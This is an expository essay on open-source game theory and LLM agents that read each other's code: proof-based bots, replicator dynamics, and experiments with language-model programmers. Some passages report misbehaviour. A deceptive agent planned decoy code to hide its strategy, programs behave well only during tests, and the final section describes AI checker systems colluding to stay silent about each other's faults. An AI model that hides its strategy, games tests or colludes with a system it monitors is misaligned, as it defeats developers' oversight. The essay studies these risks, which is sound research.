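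If CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots are all present, PrudentBots earn more than the first two and at least as much as FairBots. CooperateBots and DefectBots therefore die out. FairBots and PrudentBots then earn 3 points each, and selection no longer favours either.

Chance can still change their shares. If PrudentBots disappear, CooperateBots can return, because they too earn 3 among FairBots. A rare DefectBot earns 1 + 4c, where c is the share of CooperateBots, so DefectBots can invade once CooperateBots make up more than half the population.

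The longer the drift has gone on, the further defectors spread. If CooperateBots have reached 60 percent when a few defectors arrive, the defectors peak at about 9 percent. They then have fewer CooperateBots to exploit, FairBots outperform them, and the population returns to full cooperation with CooperateBots at about 38 percent. If CooperateBots have reached 90 percent, defectors peak at about 89 percent. FairBots eventually recover here too, but their share first falls to about 7 percent. In a population of 20 that is one or two programs, and if they die out by chance, every program defects from then on.

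PrudentBots prevent this as long as they remain in the population. If they make up 10 percent of it and the rest are FairBots, a rare CooperateBot earns 2.7 points and every other program earns at least 3.

### Programs that behave unexpectedly

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reverses FairBot's default with a program called CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs with enough time to search defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than FairBot. Löb's theorem applies as it does to FairBot, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If there were a proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, and by the theorem this implies that such a proof exists.

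They left open what happens when CUPOD meets FairBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this for one proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, which leaves CUPOD, the program that cooperates by default, with nothing.

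Limits on computation can leave a program open to exploitation. A CUPOD that can consider only proofs of up to ten characters cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. FairBot is safer because it defects when a partner is too complicated for it to analyse. It may miss a chance to cooperate, but its partner cannot exploit it.

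Specialists can also misjudge programs of a few lines. One such program defects if its own cooperation would imply that the other program defects. Critch and his co-authors expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a high enough limit, it defects against every opponent.

PrudentBot's position is uncertain for a related reason. To cooperate with a FairBot, it must prove that FairBot would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot can use a stronger proof system for this step. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to limited proofs, but Critch and colleagues were not sure all of them would. According to Duclaux and colleagues, whether the necessary proof fits within PrudentBot's limit depends on an open problem in mathematical logic. If it does not fit, PrudentBot defects against FairBots and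 its own copies, so it would play exactly like DefectBot against the programs in the table and could not protect FairBots from drift.

### Running the other program

A program can't check every possible proof in practice, because even an alphabet of only ten symbols gives 10⁵⁰ strings of 50 characters. Running the other program to see what it does also fails if both programs try it, since each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes.

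The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld found a way round this. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and each earlier one copies that move.

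The 5 percent chance of cooperating regardless makes the program slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it earns 0.95 points on average, and DefectBot earns 1.2. In a population of defectors, it therefore spreads only once its share exceeds about 2.7 percent, whereas FairBot can spread from any starting share. Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and his co-authors reply that a program could search more efficiently by first trying the statements most likely to break the circle.

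### A larger population, and partial information

Duclaux and colleagues also tested FairBot, which they called DupocBot, in a population of eight programs. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which make cheating less tempting than usual, and ran the replicator equation from 1,000 random starting mixtures. Every run ended in full cooperation. FairBot survived in all of them, usually alongside CooperateBot and a program that treats others as they treat CooperateBot. Other programs could exploit those two, but none of the eight could earn more against FairBots than FairBots earned against one another.

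Some of the results depend on the same open problem as PrudentBot's. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, 95.9 percent of runs reached full cooperation, and the rest were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

In another set of simulations, programs had only partial information about each other. Each program received a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each, and cooperated if those it would normally cooperate with had a combined probability above some level. When that level was 50 percent, full cooperation became stable once information about behaviour removed 14 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When the level was 80 percent, the information had to remove 48 percent of the uncertainty, and programs that demanded certainty needed complete information. All populations with at least the required information, and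 no others, reached full cooperation.

These thresholds are encouragingly low, but the programs only had to tell eight known types apart. Outside a simulation, anyone can write a ninth.

### Language models as programmers

People wrote the programs in this theory by hand until language models could code well enough to take part. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand other players' code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

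The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs had no descriptive class names or comments. It was still right 84 percent of the time when random strings replaced nearly all the names in the code, so it was not just recognising familiar labels. Some smaller models scored below 50 percent when they had to answer at once, but did much better when they could reason step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

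Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pairing of agents played ten contests of ten stages each. Between stages, both agents read the program their opponent had just used and wrote a new one. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played.

The three types of agent differed only in their prompts. Cooperative agents had to maximise their score without deceiving or harming their opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents had permission to mislead opponents, including through how they wrote their code. Plain maximisers only had to maximise their score.

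They played two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. The prisoner's dilemma had the usual payoffs and was repeated for ten rounds in each stage. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin but loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of the player's colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

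All types generally earned most when paired with cooperative agents. The other types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. A second language model classified the programs' tactics. By its classification, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, and deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often.

The types' average payoffs then went into the replicator equation, with these results:

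| Game | What selection favoured | Change in the programs over ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Either all cooperative or all deceptive agents, depending on the starting mixture | Simpler, closer to tit-for-tat |
| Coin Game | Plain maximisers from every starting mixture | More complex, with a slight decline at the end |

Deception therefore did not reliably help agents, but letting them read each other's code did not eliminate it. In the Coin Game, selection removed both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

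It is hard to tell how much reading code contributed to these results. The same two agents met repeatedly, so reciprocity could have supported cooperation without any code, as it did in the tournaments of language models. Programs also inspected their opponents' code much less after the first stage. Agents still adapted to each other between stages, and only 9.9 percent of their later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. Repeating the experiment with the code hidden would show what transparency added.

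One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program contained neither, so a careful reader could have found the prediction step, though a better programmer might have carried out the deception.

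In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, a more forgiving version of CliqueBot. Over ten matches of 20 rounds each, these programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After both cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The same model wrote the two programs in each match separately but from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than programs from rival companies would be.

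### Showing one program and running another

All of this assumes that an agent runs the code it shows. A company could publish a FairBot and secretly run a DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes in which players do not randomise are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

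Imperfect checks can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a FairBot discovers the switch with probability v and then defects. The cheat earns 5(1 − v) + v, or 5 − 4v, which is less than the 3 points for honest cooperation if v is above one half. Without a further penalty for cheating, inspections of the running program would have to catch more than half of all switches.

Testing a program's behaviour instead of reading its code has a similar weakness, because a program may behave well only during tests, as the organisms in Avida did.

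### Code that nobody can interpret

An AI company could give a rival its model's weights, but the rival could not tell what the model will do by reading billions of numbers, as it could by reading a ten-line program. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will cooperate. Duclaux and the other researchers regard the gap between their small programs and these models as a major obstacle, and hope that research into the models' internal workings will narrow it.

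Agents could write a short program for each negotiation and commit to following it, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. This works in practice, but the interpretations are not certain to be correct.

An approximate reader can still support cooperation if it is accurate enough. Suppose that conditional cooperators cooperate only with partners they classify as their own kind, and that each makes mistakes independently. If they classify each partner correctly with 88 percent probability, they earn more than defectors once they make up about 8 percent of the population. At 70 percent accuracy, they need to make up about 42 percent, and below about 63 percent accuracy, they earn less than defectors whatever their share of the population.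 The best model's score on the 239 programs would be easily high enough, but nobody had written those programs to fool a reader.

### Unequal readers

Agents with more computing power can analyse opponents that cannot analyse them. In a single prisoner's dilemma, FairBot is safe from such agents because it defects against anything it cannot understand, but this also loses it possible partners. Barasz and his co-authors describe a series of increasingly slow FairBots, and any program of the type they study that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with the slowest of them.

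In other games, an agent may lose badly if others can read its code but it cannot read theirs. A program that plays rock-paper-scissors by a fixed rule loses every round to one that has read the rule. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has read tit-for-tat's code can safely defect in the last round. A buyer's agent whose code contains the line "pay up to $100" will probably pay close to $100, even if the seller would have accepted $60. Selection would favour agents that keep such information private, unless they can reveal their promises without revealing the rest of their code.

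A program can also benefit from having its code read. If a program always plays hawk in the hawk-dove game, an opponent that reads its code does best by playing dove. With the payoffs used earlier, the hawk program earns 1.8 and the opponent earns 0.8. The opponent has more information but earns less, like a thief who learns that an owner is vengeful.

Even an agent with no such weakness can lose to programs that single it out. For any program, someone can write another that defects against it and cooperates with all others. When Duclaux and the other researchers added two such "troll" programs to their population of eight, 97.5 percent of runs still reached full cooperation. The trolls can keep FairBot rare for a long time by defecting against it while cooperating with DefectBot. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copies, has the same effect on every other program.

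### Cooperation that people do not want

A company may use one AI system to check another's work. If both systems would benefit from staying silent about each other's faults, but each could gain by reporting the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which reporting is defection. If they could read each other's code, they might both manage to stay silent. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion, and their simulations suggest that it becomes easier as the systems learn more about each other. Developers who want an independent check therefore have a reason to read both systems' code themselves but keep each system from reading the other's.
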